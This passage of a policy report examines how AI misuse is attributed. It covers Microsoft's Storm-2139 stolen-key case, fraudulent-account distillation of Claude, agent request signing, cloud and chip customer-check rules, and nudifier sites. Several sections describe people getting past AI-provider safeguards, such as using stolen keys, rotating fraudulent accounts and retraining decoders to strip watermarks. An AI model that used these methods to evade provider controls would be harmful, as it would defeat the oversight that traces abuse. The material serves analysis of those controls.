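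Microsoft also had to persuade a court in Virginia that the court had jurisdiction over people in Iran and Vietnam. It argued that the group had saved its images to a computer in the state and had chosen web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", which are administered by two organisations in Reston, Virginia. Such arguments may be enough for a court to hear the case and order the seizure of a website, but they don't give it a practical way to make someone in Iran pay damages.

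### What happened afterwards

In May 2025, Microsoft said it was referring people in the United States and elsewhere to law enforcement. More than a year later, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its cases, credited the lawsuit with cutting off the group's income but listed no arrest, conviction or award of damages. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* shows no outcome for the Storm-2139 suit either. Microsoft's timeline does list such results for some other cases. In February 2026, for example, an Egyptian court imposed prison sentences of two to three years on members of a group that sold phishing kits.

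Unusually for a case about attribution, Microsoft disrupted the group before it could name anyone. It cancelled the keys in July and took control of the website under the first court order, when all the defendants were still "John Does". Much of the public evidence on their identities came afterwards, from people frightened by the lawsuit, so attribution was partly a result of enforcement.

It is harder to tell how much abuse the seizure prevented. Microsoft has published no count of stolen-key use before and after. Customers who lost access to its service may also have switched to another company's. The amended complaint describes software set up to use what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and other members allegedly offered access to several companies' models. Microsoft does say that an earlier action, taken in 2023 against a Vietnamese operation called Storm-1152 that had created about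 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

### What companies ask customers to prove

AI companies have started to check some customers' identities instead of relying on what customers tell them. Anthropic was introducing such checks by April 2026, when TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for proof of identity in "a few use cases", such as when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or when it runs routine checks on accounts.

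An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and student cards. Someone signing up for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to consider an appeal, and says it will disclose them if the law requires. Police with a valid legal order could therefore get a verified name, which an e-mail address and a payment card may not provide.

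Companies also give some customers more freedom than others. Microsoft decides who may use OpenAI's models on Azure, and only customers with a further approval can fully control the content filters. It is sensible to loosen the filters for a hospital that has to discuss injuries, or to exempt a law firm with confidential files from having its prompts stored. But an account with both exemptions would be the most useful kind to steal, because a thief with its key could get weaker filters and leave no stored prompts behind.

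Some bans apply to whole countries. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for what it says are national security reasons. To enforce this ban, it needs to know who owns a customer as well as where the customer is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could give its true address and a genuine registration number and still be covered by the ban.

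An identity check would not have stopped Storm-2139 from using the stolen keys, because the companies that owned them were real and could have passed it. Thieves have kept using this method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that stole AI keys while breaking into companies, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking member had scanned 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Companies can limit this kind of theft by using keys that expire quickly, or by noticing when a customer's key is suddenly used in a new way.

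### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

The largest disclosed campaigns used accounts that were false from the start. Their purpose was distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies in February 2026 of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of

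16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account,

which a busy programmer could reach without raising suspicion. Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts with each other. A prompt that looks harmless once looks different when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic says linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
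| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods and timing; details of the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Details of the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Details of the requests and its infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |

This is a much better result than Microsoft could get from its account records on Storm-2139, even though the accounts Anthropic traced were fraudulent. Anthropic identified the companies from many small traces, none of them sufficient alone, such as network addresses and reports from other AI companies that had seen the same behaviour. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. An offender who makes millions of requests leaves far more of these traces than a person who makes one fake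 recording.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported. It described the types of evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Just Security reports that OpenAI also complained, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

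The campaigns grew after February. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based companies, and it linked the largest to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts that campaign at 151 million exchanges, about nine times the total for all three companies in February. The operators also used stolen credit cards and keys.

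In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data the copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges shrank by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as in the February cases, and if it shrank by 99%, about 1.5 million would. The methods make copying less productive, and Anthropic can use them without knowing which company is behind an account.

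Banning an account doesn't require its user's name either. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators ban the accounts involved in any case, but attribute activity to somebody only "where the evidence allows". Sometimes they can identify an organisation but not a person. Anthropic linked one spying operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state, but publicly described one of the operators only as a Russian speaker with the online name "JackPoterz".

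### AI resellers and phone resellers

Many of the false accounts belonged to resellers, which sell access to Claude and other models to customers who can't or don't want to buy it directly. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The small phone companies that Adrian Abramovich described to the Senate disguised robocalls in much the same way.

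American phone companies now have to register with the FCC and answer tracebacks, but AI resellers have no such duties. If Anthropic finds a reseller behind 20,000 accounts, it can ban them all, but it can't make the reseller identify its customers without going to court. AI companies warn each other about suspicious activity. Anthropic, for example, says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but this is voluntary and other companies don't have to ban the reseller.

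In both industries, people also use stolen or invented business identities. Some phone companies registered with the FCC under the stolen identities of other businesses. In a 2026 lawsuit described by the law blog internetcases, Microsoft alleged that two people had created more than 580 fraudulent business accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold the certificates to criminals who used them to disguise malware. A false A-level signature similarly makes a phone call look trustworthy.

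Stricter identity checks would make false accounts more expensive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reseller had to pay $20 to borrow a real person's identity for each account. Twenty-four thousand accounts would then cost

24,000 × $20 = $480,000.

That would make most small frauds unprofitable, but a large technology company might consider it a cheap way to copy a rival's model. The checks would also give Anthropic 24,000 real names, nearly all from people who had only lent or sold their identities. An offender who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware doesn't need an account with an AI company, although the company that rents out the hardware may have records.

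### AI agents on websites and phone lines

When an AI agent acts on other people's systems, its actions are even harder to link to an account. If an agent places fraudulent orders on a shop's website, the shop sees requests from a computer in a data centre. The AI provider may have a record of who gave the agent its instructions, but the shop doesn't know which provider to ask.

Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents something like a licence plate to solve this problem. On the web, the company that runs an agent can do this by signing the agent's requests. As with signed phone calls, the company signs with a private key and the recipient checks the signature. Each signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so that nobody can copy it and use it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing the requests of ChatGPT's web-browsing agent in 2025, and Cloudflare,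 which handles traffic for many websites, helps its customers recognise signed agents.

A shop can use a signature of this kind to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but not to identify the deployer. The shop would have to report the time and address of the fraudulent order to OpenAI, which could then look for the account. The signature is like a phone company's B-level signature, which shows only that the company knows its customer. But the phone company has to cooperate with a traceback, while an AI provider can wait for a court order.

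The provider could add a number for each customer that stays the same from one visit to the next. The shop could then block one dishonest customer without blocking everyone who uses the agent, and the police could ask the provider whose number it was. But a permanent number would also let websites combine their records and track lawful customers across the web. Using a different number for each website would prevent most of this tracking, and the provider could still match all of a customer's numbers to one account. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe goes further by tying every agent to a verified person.

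Signing is voluntary, and a website that rejected every unsigned request would also turn away human visitors, whose browsers don't sign requests. An agent that works through a user's own browser can look like the user. A larger group of agents sends requests that the provider can't sign. The Russian-speaking operator in Anthropic's September report ran Claude inside custom software and attacked victims from disposable rented servers. The requests that reached the victims came from those servers, so a rule requiring Anthropic to sign its agents' requests would not have covered them. Anthropic could trace the operation because the instructions still passed through its systems.

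Agents that make phone calls are easier to trace, because they have to use a phone company and companies must help with tracebacks. An agent that cheats someone through a web form may leave only the address of a rented server. The phone company's signature doesn't show whether the caller is an AI, but a traceback works the same way for human and AI callers. It might end at a business that rents out AI callers, and investigators would then need that business to identify its customer, as they needed Life and Voice Broadcasting to identify Steve Kramer.

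Agent signatures would also have the weakness that Storm-2139 exploited. If a thief takes over a customer's account and uses the customer's agent, the provider will sign the agent's requests as usual, and every record will lead to the customer.

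## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server has an account with the server's owner but not with an AI company. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to establish who their foreign customers are. The department appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. In November 2026, it instead tried to reach large foreign users through a rule on the chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

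### What cloud companies would have had to do

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of processing power, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave its reasons in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are, so a legal demand for records may not produce a name.

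The proposal was based on two executive orders. According to the National Law Review, President Trump issued Order 13984 in January 2021 and President Biden issued Order 14110 in October 2023. Trump's order told the department to propose identity checks on foreign customers and let it restrict some of those customers. Biden's order added checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreigners who train large AI models.

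Each cloud company would have had to write and follow a "customer identification programme". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect at least:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which they would use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an e-mail address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

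If the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. The provider could check this with documents or in other ways, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used by the customer.

The internet addresses would probably have helped investigators most, because a hacker only has to give a false name once but has to hide their location on every visit.

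American customers would have been exempt from verification. A provider would still have had to collect enough information from every customer to tell who was American, and take reasonable care with anyone who claimed to be. This left an obvious loophole for a foreign offender with an American front company.

### Resellers, training runs and bans

American resellers counted as cloud companies and had the same duties. Foreign resellers are outside the department's direct reach, so the proposal regulated them through their suppliers. A cloud company could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. A cloud company that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem had to end the relationship within 30 days. The FCC's proposal on upstream phone companies relies on the same idea.

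Cloud companies had a separate duty to report AI training. A company that knew a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large model with possible uses in hacking had 15 days to tell the department. The report had to identify the customer and give the expected number of calculations, the dates, the type of chip and the precautions against theft of the finished model. A company also counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that such training was happening, so it couldn't escape the duty by deliberately not asking.

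The department could also have barred customers or set conditions on their accounts. It could have done this to a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for hacking or supplying them to hackers, or to everyone in a country where a significant number of people did either. Each measure would have lasted up to a year unless the department renewed it.

These bans would have taken effect too slowly to do much against a hacker who can replace a server in an afternoon. The draft text gave cloud companies at least 180 days to act, although the accompanying explanation mentions 30. By comparison, phone companies had two days to stop accepting calls from the eight companies that the FCC expelled in November 2026.

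### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports and checks by foreign resellers. The older order remains in effect, and a March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register lists it among the measures taken under a national emergency over foreign hacking. The notice extends that emergency for another year.

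The department could therefore still finish the part on identity checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. None of the department's later rules on computing power adopts it, so American cloud companies do not yet have to collect the information it would require from foreign customers, though other laws, such as sanctions, may require them to know more about those customers. When the department first asked for comments in 2021, companies told it that they normally required an e-mail address and a payment method.

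### Why regulators are interested in computing power

The case for using cloud companies as gatekeepers comes largely from research on the most advanced AI models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed identity checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train such a model.

The argument depends on computing power being easier to control than algorithms and training data, which anyone can copy and no one can take back once copied. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and its owner decides who uses it. Cloud companies already measure that use because they bill for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the market as dominated by four large providers, so a regulator could cover most of it by dealing with a few companies.

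Egan and Heim also thought controls on rented chips could be more precise than controls on chip sales. A government can't easily recover a chip after export, but a cloud company can limit how much a customer rents and stop the service at any time.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further, arguing that cloud companies should keep records for regulators, check what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Without reading a customer's data, cloud companies could often tell from information they already had whether the customer was training a large model and how much computing power the training used.

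Both papers were mainly about identifying developers of very powerful models, a small group of organisations with large budgets. The department's proposal applied the idea to every foreign account, including that of a hacker who rents one cheap server.

### What banks' identity checks catch and cost

The law firm Wilson Sonsini compared the proposed checks to banks' anti-money-laundering checks. American banks also have to form a reasonable belief about who each customer is, and the 25% test for a company's owners comes from banking rules. But the proposed cloud checks were weaker in several ways.

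| | American banks | The 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the company verifies | All customers | Foreign customers and owners |
| Government identification number | Required | Left out as too burdensome |
| Records kept after an account closes | Five years | Two years |
| What the company reports | Suspicious transactions and large cash payments | Large AI training runs |

The most important difference is that banks must monitor what customers do with their accounts and report anything suspicious, while the cloud proposal only asked for comments on whether companies should report warning signs of hacking.

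Even under the stricter banking rules, authorities intercept little laundered money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities probably seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. This figure doesn't include crimes the rules deterred, or convictions that relied on bank records but led to no recovered money.

The checks are also expensive. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had spent about $2.4 billion in a year on rules against money laundering and on sanctions, and had filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Among banks that kept track, typically about 4% of the reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about 26,000 reports drew an inquiry, at a cost of

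$2,400,000,000 / 26,000 ≈ $92,000 each.

The institute has an interest in making the rules look wasteful. The money also paid for other duties, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. Still, a cloud company that reported every suspicious customer would probably produce a similar number of reports that nobody followed up.

Research on shell companies tests identity checks more directly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and e-mailed thousands of firms worldwide that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none. Firms in the United States did worse than those in many tax havens. An offender could therefore evade a rule that requires cloud providers to verify only foreign customers by setting up an anonymous American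 company and renting servers in its name.

Bank records help investigators who already have an account number. The equivalent for a cloud company is a server's internet address, which a hacking victim can often find in its own logs. With verified customer records, the police could trace the address to a name, unless the customer had used a front company or a stolen account.

### How much computing power misuse needs

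Biden's order set an initial reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for a training run. The department's proposal didn't fix a number and left the department to set and update the technical conditions later. A good consumer graphics card can do about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so in an hour it does

10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10¹⁷.

The threshold is nearly 300 million times that amount. The same card would have to run at full speed for more than 31,000 years to reach it.

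| Hardware, running at full speed | Total calculations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer card for an hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | About 1/280,000,000 |
| One consumer card for a year | 3.2 × 10²¹ | About 1/32,000 |
| 1,000 data-centre chips for 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | About 1/39 |
| 50,000 data-centre chips for 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 times |

The last two rows assume chips that do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

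A person can clone a voice from a short recording on the consumer card in the first row. Cloning the voice that Deborah Del Mastro heard, or the one in the fake Biden call, would therefore take hundreds of millions of times less computing than the threshold for a training report. Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to include an hour on one graphics card would also cover an enormous number of students, film editors and people playing video games, and no cloud company could report a card in someone's bedroom.

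Adapting an existing model also takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model is using a model that another company spent months training, and only that original training would come near the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, which is why Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that regulators could adjust.

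The identity checks had no size threshold, so they would have covered a foreigner who rented a single graphics card for an hour to clone a voice. But the name in the cloud company's records would help the police only if some evidence led them to that company. A hacking victim may have the rented server's IP address, but a cloned voice arrives by phone, and nothing in the sound identifies the machine that generated it.

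Customer checks on rented hardware are best at identifying people who train or run large models, or who attack other computers from a rented server. They might also help against a fraud ring that uses AI voices in thousands of calls at once, since it would probably need more hardware than fits in a house. They can't identify someone who makes one recording at home.

### Objections to checking cloud customers

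The department estimated that the proposal would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many businesses resell cloud services. It assumed 25 affected companies for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one, a number that includes every American telecommunications reseller.

Both estimates also assume very few customers. Checking an account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, and even the high estimate allows for only 1,000 new accounts per company each year. If a large cloud company opened a million foreign accounts in a year, a number chosen only for illustration, it alone would spend

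1,000,000 × $39 = $39 million.

Automated checks would cost much less per account, but they would also be easier to fool with a borrowed identity.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to encourage good security practices instead, so that cloud companies would detect and stop abuse. The proposal already let companies apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had an approved programme for doing this, though they would still have had to report large training runs. Such programmes might stop more attacks than collecting names would, but the police would have less information for investigating attacks afterwards.

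Another complaint was that the proposal covered too much. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition could include "virtually any service provided over the Internet" where users enter information. That is an exaggeration, because the definition refers to services on which customers can run their own software. But the department said the definition would cover services that look up web addresses or deliver copies of web pages, which few people would think of as renting a computer.

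To protect privacy, the department left out national identification numbers and required companies to restrict access to the records. It still asked companies to log when and from where foreign customers used their accounts, and to keep the logs for years. Anyone who stole those records would learn a lot about the customers. The method Heim and colleagues described is less intrusive, because a company can measure how many chips a customer uses without recording much about the person. But it works only for the largest customers, so it can't identify someone who rented a small server to attack a hospital.

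ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign customers might switch to other providers and lose trust in American ones. It also said the government had published too little evidence that the proposal was necessary or would work. If hackers left, American companies would be rid of some bad customers, but American investigators would lose access to the hackers' records, since a foreign cloud company could ignore their demands. To address this, Egan and Heim proposed persuading other countries to adopt similar rules, as governments have done with banks. For small servers, nearly every country would have to agree, because a hacker needs only one company that doesn't check customers' identities.

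Moving to a foreign provider is harder for a customer who needs thousands of advanced AI chips. American export controls apply to many of these chips wherever they are, so the United States can put conditions on foreign data centres that want to buy them.

### How Chinese companies got around the chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Companies could still get computing power in several ways that did not involve openly shipping chips to China.

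The simplest way around the export controls on chips was to rent computing power. A data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet, so the chips never entered China or belonged to a Chinese company. Before November 2026, no rule clearly required a chip seller to get a licence because of who would rent the chips, although the government now takes a stricter view of some earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls that view "contestable".

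A Chinese company could also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. This has required a licence since 2023, but the requirement became less clear in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement still applied to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

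Others smuggled the chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. The wide range shows how little anyone knew about where the chips had gone. In December 2025, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its members allegedly bought through straw purchasers, lied about the destination and relabelled the chips with the name of an apparently fake company. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

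### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies when chips are later transferred, or when a data centre that bought them for other customers starts serving Chinese ones.

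"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. For the 16-bit calculations common in AI training, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion calculations a second,

or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. That equals about 7,500 of the consumer cards in the earlier example, or 750 of the data-centre chips. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than four years, so the rule applies to much smaller operations than the one in Biden's order. It is still far above anything a person would need to clone voices.

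The rule is an export control, but nobody can follow it without knowing the data centre's customers. The chip seller has to consider which companies will use the chips, where those companies are headquartered and who ultimately owns them. Export law, like the 2024 proposal, treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. The data centre operator has to add up the computing power it provides to all the companies concerned, including across sites that work together as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping these customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

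An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), was more explicit about customer checks. It dates from January and covers licences to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China itself. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter has to describe how the buyer checks its own customers to prevent prohibited remote use, and list intended remote users in China and several other countries. In effect, the government made customer checks a condition of buying the chips after failing to make them a general duty of cloud companies.

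To prevent smuggling, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where buyers might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them.

A Chinese company could still try to hide behind a local business with no formal Chinese parent, as the buyers in the smuggling case allegedly hid behind straw purchasers. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. Splitting the work this way would be inconvenient for training one large model, which works best when all the chips are close together, but less so for running many copies of a trained model.

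Data centre operators that already provided significant computing power to the companies concerned have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. The government may restrict future chip purchases by operators that carry on without one. That could cost a business far more than a fine if it has to keep buying new chips to compete.

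## Sites that make fake nude images: operators abroad and without names

For a small fee, websites and apps known as "nudifiers" turn an uploaded photograph of a clothed woman or girl into a realistic picture of her naked. This takes far too little computing power to fall under any rule on rented chips. Sharing such pictures without consent is illegal in many places, but the people who run these services often live abroad and hide behind shell companies.

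The customers can be much easier to find, because they often know their victims. Fortune (2024) reported that a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of girls at their school. The tool that made the pictures was still online. Punishing the pupils did not stop other people from using it, so some prosecutors and companies have gone after the services.

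### What disappears with an open-weight model

Many nudifiers rely on open-weight image models. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), people have trained these models further on pornographic images, and some versions can replace a clothed body with a naked one while keeping the face. A site's operator can run such a model without an account at an AI company, so no AI company has a copy of the request or can add a watermark or a signed provenance record to the picture. AI companies also have no way to cut off the operator's access, whereas Microsoft could cancel the keys that Storm-2139 had stolen.

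Victims often can't tell which service to complain about. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, said in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that it is "almost impossible" to determine which website made a picture. Pindrop could trace the fake Biden recording to ElevenLabs because only ElevenLabs ran the software that made it. If several sites use versions of the same open-weight model, a similar analysis of a picture might identify the model but not the site.

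Users of an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, could turn off its watermark by deleting one line of code. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues tried to prevent this by building the mark into the model's weights. They retrained the decoder, the part that turns the model's internal numbers into pixels, to put a hidden signature in every picture. Their detector recognised more than 90% of pictures even when only a tenth of each remained after cropping, with fewer than one false match in a million.

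The signature survived changes to the picture much better than changes to the model. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues removed it by training the decoder further, without noticeably harming the pictures. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that further training on ordinary text similarly weakened the mark in text models that had learned to watermark their own output. People who adapt models for nudifiers already know how to retrain them. They could also replace a marked decoder with an unmarked one from an older release. Developers can't recall those releases, and according to the San Francisco complaint, they continue to circulate after newer versions add safeguards.

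A customer of a nudifier site still leaves more evidence than someone who runs the model at home, because the customer usually signs in and pays through other companies. The site's operator may ignore a subpoena, but Google or PayPal will probably answer one.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney Chiu sued the owners of 16 of the world's most visited nudifier sites. He told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had gone after them before. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named five companies and one person, and included placeholders ("Does") for 50 unnamed defendants. By March 2025, the city had matched 22 sites to five companies and five people. Pena (2025) reported in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* that the city had identified operators by contacting the search and payment companies that the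 sites used.

The amended complaint gives the locations and numbers of sites below, and Chiu described the progress of the case to Mantzarlis in February 2026.

| Defendant | Location | Sites | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | 2 | Settled |
| One individual | Illinois | 1 | Settled |
| Itai Tech | United Kingdom | 5 | City expected a default judgment |
| Defirex and CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 2 | City expected default judgments |
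| One individual | China | 2 | City had not managed to serve the court papers |
| Sol Ecom | Florida company with a Los Angeles address | 7 | No outcome given |
| Three individuals | Estonia and Spain | 3 | No outcome given |

Both defendants who settled were in the United States. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites for itself and its owners, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The foreign companies have less reason to answer the lawsuit. A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who never appears, as one did against Steve Kramer, but collecting the money in Estonia or Britain would be harder.

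Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher, told Fortune that the city might use a default judgment to reach the domain registrars, web hosts and payment firms that keep a site running, even if the site's owners never appeared in court. Some registrars, which sell web addresses, and some registries, which run the master list for each ending such as ".com", had already voluntarily helped the city take sites down.

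By June 2025, 10 of the most visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Chiu put the number at 11 in February 2026, about two-thirds of the original 16. He added "at least in California", which matters because an operator can block Californian visitors and still serve everyone else.

The count also covers web addresses, and one service can have several. In March 2025, all seven addresses that the city linked to Sol Ecom appeared to have closed, including several for Clothoff, one of the best-known nudifiers. But TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*, written after a new lawsuit in October 2025, found that Clothoff was still available on the web and through the messaging app Telegram. Another pair of defendants moved their "undress" feature to a site with a new name months before the city sued, and assured customers that "everything's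 staying the same for you".

Legal experts have also warned that suits like this one could lead to wider First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

### Who runs Clothoff?

Reporters and lawyers have given different answers about who runs these sites. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) started with the web addresses. Clothoff and three other nudifiers had nearly identical pages, and some of their addresses redirected to each other. One server hosted 35 addresses, most of them for nudifiers. Older copies of three Clothoff pages listed the owner as Itai Tech, the British company that San Francisco later sued over other sites.

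Bellingcat then followed the payments. A Clothoff salesperson sent customers to an account on G2A, a marketplace for video games, where they appeared to buy game codes but received credits for fake nudes. The account's profile listed a Delaware company whose chief executive was a businessman in Valencia. A second suspected account listed a New Zealand company, and the same businessman owned 96 of its 100 shares. He did not reply to Bellingcat's questions. Clothoff had given an AI blog an interview with its supposed chief executive, whose portrait appeared to be AI-generated.

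A six-month Guardian investigation, also from early 2024, led to Belarus and Russia through businesses registered in Europe and front companies in London. It linked a brother and sister in Belarus to the app. San Francisco's lawyers named Sol Ecom instead, but only "on information and belief", which means they believed it but had no direct knowledge. Indicator reported that the October 2025 lawsuit, by a 17-year-old in New Jersey, names a company in the British Virgin Islands and the same siblings.

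These findings could all be partly right. One company could own the web addresses while another collected the money and people in a third country wrote the software. A court order against the company that collects the money would do little if the others could replace it within a week. The investigators named many parties, but it is still unclear which of them could shut Clothoff down.

The New Jersey teenager had first sued users of Clothoff, including a classmate who she says used it on a photo of her at the beach. She wanted to find out what had happened and which pictures they had used. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that people in such cases invoke their right not to incriminate themselves, because the claims involve federal child pornography law, so knowing who used the service didn't easily lead to the people who ran it. Clothoff says that nobody can use it to make sexual images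 of children and that it blocks attempts to make images of people who haven't consented.

Her complaint also alleges that several other nudifiers use Clothoff's software through a paid connection. If so, closing Clothoff could disable several sites at once, including some whose owners nobody has identified.

### Payment firms and sign-in services

The San Francisco complaint describes how customers signed in and paid at 16 of the 22 sites. Fifteen accepted Google accounts, and nine accepted accounts from the chat service Discord. Seven took payment through PayPal. The city's lawyers believed that all 16 took cryptocurrency and that another seven took nothing else.

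Google could stop these sites from using its sign-in service, but the sites could replace it with an e-mail form, as one of the 16 already had. Investigators would also no longer be able to ask Google which of its accounts had used a site.

Losing payment services should hurt more, because many potential customers don't own cryptocurrency. One site in Bellingcat's investigation gave customers detailed instructions for buying it. The two defendants who moved their "undress" feature took bank cards on the old site but apparently only cryptocurrency on the new one. The complaint gives no reason for the change, and no sales figures show how many customers they lost.

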